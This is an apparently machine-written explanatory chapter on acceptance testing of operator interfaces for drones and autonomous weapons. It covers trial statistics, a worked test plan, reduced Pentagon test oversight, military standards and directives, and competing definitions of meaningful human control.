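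Inspectors need a checklist, and *Battle Management Command and Control (BMC2) Human Machine Interface (HMI) Design Guide* (Nelson and Bolla, 2005) gives one for US Air Force workstations, based partly on interviews with operators. The system should always show its status and offer a clearly marked way out of an unwanted state. Alarms should name the problem in words, not by an arbitrary code number, and only urgent ones should interrupt the operator. The Predator station at Nogales sounded the same tone for every fault, so it would have failed the check on alarms. Several people should inspect the interface separately. In studies by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, one inspector found about a third of the known problems on average, and five together found about three quarters.

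In a walkthrough, testers go through a task step by step, asking each time whether the operator will know what to do, find the control, connect it with the intended action and see that the action worked. Testers walking through a transfer of control between the two Predator consoles would have come to the lever that could stop the engine. A walkthrough doesn't require finished software, so testers can find such a fault while it is still cheap to fix.

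Simulation is the first stage at which testers can observe what operators do. The participants should match the future crews in experience, training and handedness, and wear the same gloves. Testers record every response time, not just the mean, because the slowest responses cause the harm. To measure situation awareness, they can use Endsley's method of freezing the simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions such as which aircraft has the least fuel. This tests operators' knowledge directly instead of relying on their ratings of their own awareness.

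Testers should also insert wrong recommendations and count how often operators approve them and how often they reject right ones. The second count is needed because an operator who rejects everything never approves a wrong recommendation but is no use to the commander.

Field trials add glare, vibration, radio noise and real delays. Testers should cut links without warning, then ask the pilot where the aircraft will go before showing its position. They should run some trials at the end of a night shift. In a 1997 experiment by Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid, people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, which is over the drink-driving limit in some countries.

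### How many failure trials are enough

Suppose that pilots take over successfully in all 30 trials of a failure. That is less reassuring than it seems. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

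The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean trials are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10 per cent. Ruling out a miss rate above 5 per cent takes 59 clean trials, and ruling out one above 1 per cent takes 299.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. The table shows how many trials it takes to rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent, and how often a system whose true rate is 2 per cent would pass.

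| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 2 per cent system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

The buyer has to choose a row before the trials begin. A tester who plans 59 trials, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93 gives a bad system a second chance to pass. If the developer changes the software to fix a miss, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

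The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and ten trials with one pilot are not. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of trials per pilot and r is how closely one pilot's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 6 pilots, 10 trials each and r = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 60 trials are then worth about 21, and a clean result leaves room for a miss rate of about 13 per cent.

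Each kind of failure needs its own trials. If testers divide 60 trials equally among frozen consoles, lost links, position errors and engine faults, each kind gets 15, which is too few to rule out a miss rate of about 18 per cent for any one kind.

### A test plan for one pilot and four aircraft

The plan below applies this to the worked case, again with invented figures. The buyer wants to know whether one pilot can supervise four aircraft that each need 30 seconds of attention after 150 seconds alone.

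The inspection and walkthrough take a week. The inspectors confirm that the buttons are 20 mm wide and that every screen shows which aircraft the pilot controls. The walkthrough checks the six touches for one request, then the five steps of a takeover.

The buyer can check peak traffic on paper first. If all four aircraft call together, the last one waits 90 seconds on average, so the system would exceed a contract limit of 90 seconds in about half of such bursts. If the time per request has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, 95 per cent of the waits will be under about 118 seconds. The buyer either accepts a limit of two minutes or orders a system with fewer aircraft per pilot.

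In the simulator, 36 pilots each fly three two-hour sessions, or 216 hours in all. In two of each pilot's sessions, chosen at random, an aircraft loses its position signal and drifts towards a restricted zone 3.6 km away. At 60 metres per second, the pilot has a minute to turn it. The third session has no failure, so pilots cannot be sure that one is coming. With a correlation of r = 0.2 between trials by the same pilot, the 72 trials count as 60 independent ones, and a clean result just meets a limit of 5 per cent. If only 12 pilots were available and each met six failures, the 72 trials would count as 36, and the lowest limit a clean result could meet would rise to 8 per cent.

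Each session also contains about 145 requests, three of them with a wrong recommendation, to match software that is wrong once in 50. Suppose the pilots approve 16 of the 324 wrong recommendations. That is only 5 per cent, but it means one wrong approval every 13.5 hours of flying. A buyer could accept that rate for pointing a camera but should reject it for releasing a weapon.

The field trial is much smaller. Ten pilots each fly two real and two simulated aircraft through one screen, with one lost link and one burst of four requests. Half the pilots fly at the end of a night shift. Even if no pilot misses the lost link, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, so the field trial cannot replace the simulator trials. The buyer uses it to check whether the simulator was realistic. If a request takes 30 seconds in the simulator but 45 in the field, four aircraft keep the pilot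 busy 92 per cent of the time, and the buyer should reject the four-aircraft version. At that pace, three aircraft would keep the pilot busy 69 per cent of the time, so the buyer could test a three-aircraft version next.

### Tests that flatter the system

Tests give misleadingly good results when the participants know the interface too well. A company's own pilots may have hundreds of hours on its screens, while the pilot at Nogales had very few on his. The buyer needs results from crews at the end of normal training, because experts' results show only the best performance the interface allows.

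Quiet scenarios are another problem, because a demonstration in which requests arrive one at a time never tests how the operator handles a queue. A test report that gives only the average workload for the flight, or a single NASA-TLX score, leaves out the peaks, when an aircraft is most likely to be lost. Buyers should ask for the workload in the busiest minute and the longest time a request waited for the operator.

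Developers who test their own systems can get misleading results without being dishonest, because they naturally choose situations they designed the system to handle. In the Air Force's DASH experiment, for instance, the company with the best planning tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand. The buyer's testers should write the scenarios, keep some of them secret from the developer and collect the raw logs. This matters more with AI, because a developer can tune a model to the test cases without making it better at anything else.

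### Fewer independent testers at the Pentagon

In the US, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks that the armed services test major weapons properly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it in May 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviews the reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. Many of the original posts were already empty; Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order.

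The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled. But in February 2026 the list covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for fielding weapons, and the remaining staff told GAO that they were overseeing weapons outside their expertise. GAO found a risk that faults would go undetected, but it did not find a case of one reaching the troops.

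Outsiders can also see fewer of the results. The office removed its annual reports from public access in 2026, although the law requires it to publish them (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is real, but an allied government considering the same weapon now has to get the test data through its contract.

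Pressure for speed affects when new test evidence is required. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth reissued in corrected form in November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, states that they should reuse relevant test data from earlier approvals. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time on unchanged equipment. For an operator, though, new software that alters the alerts or the automation's behaviour is a material change, even if the hardware is identical.

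In December 2025, GAO had recommended a different way to save time. It wanted the Pentagon's policies to call for involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing repeatedly during development and continuing to collect users' views. The Pentagon fully agreed with 7 of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with 5.

### What the standards and the directive require

MIL-STD-1472 is the US military's main standard for human engineering. Revision H dates from September 2020, and a buyer should check for later changes before naming an edition in a contract. The standard sets requirements for things like the size and spacing of controls, the legibility of text, alarms, and the range of body sizes a workstation must fit. An inspector can check most of these with a ruler, a light meter or a sound meter. But a console can meet all of them and still overload its operator, because the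 standard does not limit how many aircraft one pilot can supervise or what share of failures a pilot may miss.

ANSI/HFES 400, a civilian standard from 2021, defines nine Human Readiness Levels for tracking a design's progress. They are modelled on the technology readiness levels engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. At level 5, developers have evaluated prototypes with users in simulations of parts of the mission. Level 7 requires tests of the design in an operational environment with representative users, level 8 requires approval of the completed system, and level 9 follows successful use in service. The scale is helpful when a contractor has working hardware (a high technology level) but has hardly tested it with operators (a low human level). The buyer sets the pass marks, so the value of a level 8 rating depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

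The third document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a weapons policy that keeps the 2012 wording on "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request input from the operator. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link, it must not choose new targets.

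A tester can turn several of these requirements into trials, such as cutting the link and watching what the weapon does. But the directive gives no figures, such as how many trained operators must understand the display or how fast.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot in automatic mode is this general kind of system, and its operators failed to stop mistaken engagements in 2003. Exempt systems must still meet the design and testing requirements, but no senior official has to confirm that the operator's supervision works. The Pentagon can also waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged it to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

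The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon can also leave the limits of an operator's approval unclear. Such a weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm that arrives to find that the formation has scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks. Testers should run this scenario to see whether the operator's approval still covers what the weapon does. They should also test every mode that the crew can switch on, because some weapons can attack by themselves and need human approval only because procedures require it, and procedures can change in a day.

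A 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require supervision by operators, a way to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected targets. These requirements are much easier to test than "appropriate" judgement. The bill relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

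### What counts as human control

The American phrase is deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable because the crew of a ship under missile attack and an officer planning next week's strikes need different arrangements, but it also lets a developer call almost any level appropriate. A tester can prevent this by making the responsible commander write down, before the trials, which decisions a person must make and what that person must know.

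Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control," which is just as vague until somebody breaks it into parts. A NATO working group did so in 2019, and the National Academies list the group's five conditions, each of which a tester could measure.

| Condition | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Touches and seconds needed to reject a recommendation, compared with approving it |
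| Ability to affect the system | Share of "stop" commands that take effect, and the delay |
| Time to engage with it | Share of checks that operators finish before the deadline at peak traffic |
| Understanding of the situation | Correct answers when the simulation freezes |
| Ability to predict the system | Correct predictions of what the machine will do next |

Testers use the last measure least often, but it is one of the most useful. A tester can pause twenty scenes and ask the pilot to predict what each aircraft will do. A pilot who is right in only twelve scenes does not yet understand the machine well enough to supervise it.

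Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" is the wrong aim because it assumes simple machines and a person who micromanages them. They would give machines orders through mission command, which many Western armies use with junior officers. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to carry out the order.

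To test this, officers could give the same written order to the machine and an experienced human crew, then put both in situations where following the order literally would defeat its purpose. Testers would count how often the machine departed from the commander's intent and time how long the commander took to notice. The objection to "control" is partly unfair, because none of the five NATO conditions requires a person to steer the machine. Command also depends heavily on predicting what the machine will do, and no set of trials can cover every situation in a war. A junior officer who misjudges an order can usually explain why afterwards, and the army can hold that officer responsible.

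In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ioana Puscas treats the interface as an important means of human control but not a sufficient one, because operators also need training that keeps up with the system. On this view, testers would evaluate the interface and the training together, and repeat the test when either changes.

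The NATO conditions are the most practical starting point for acceptance testing because they produce measurements and apply to approval, veto and command. The acceptable limits for those measurements still depend on how serious a mistake would be.

The military may also accept a system for one role and use it in another. "Human in the loop" is a common promise, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told reporters that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. If commanders move from approving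 the AI's actions to monitoring them, the earlier test results will no longer apply. The pilot of the four aircraft, for example, would have to repeat the trials that included wrong recommendations, this time with a countdown running.
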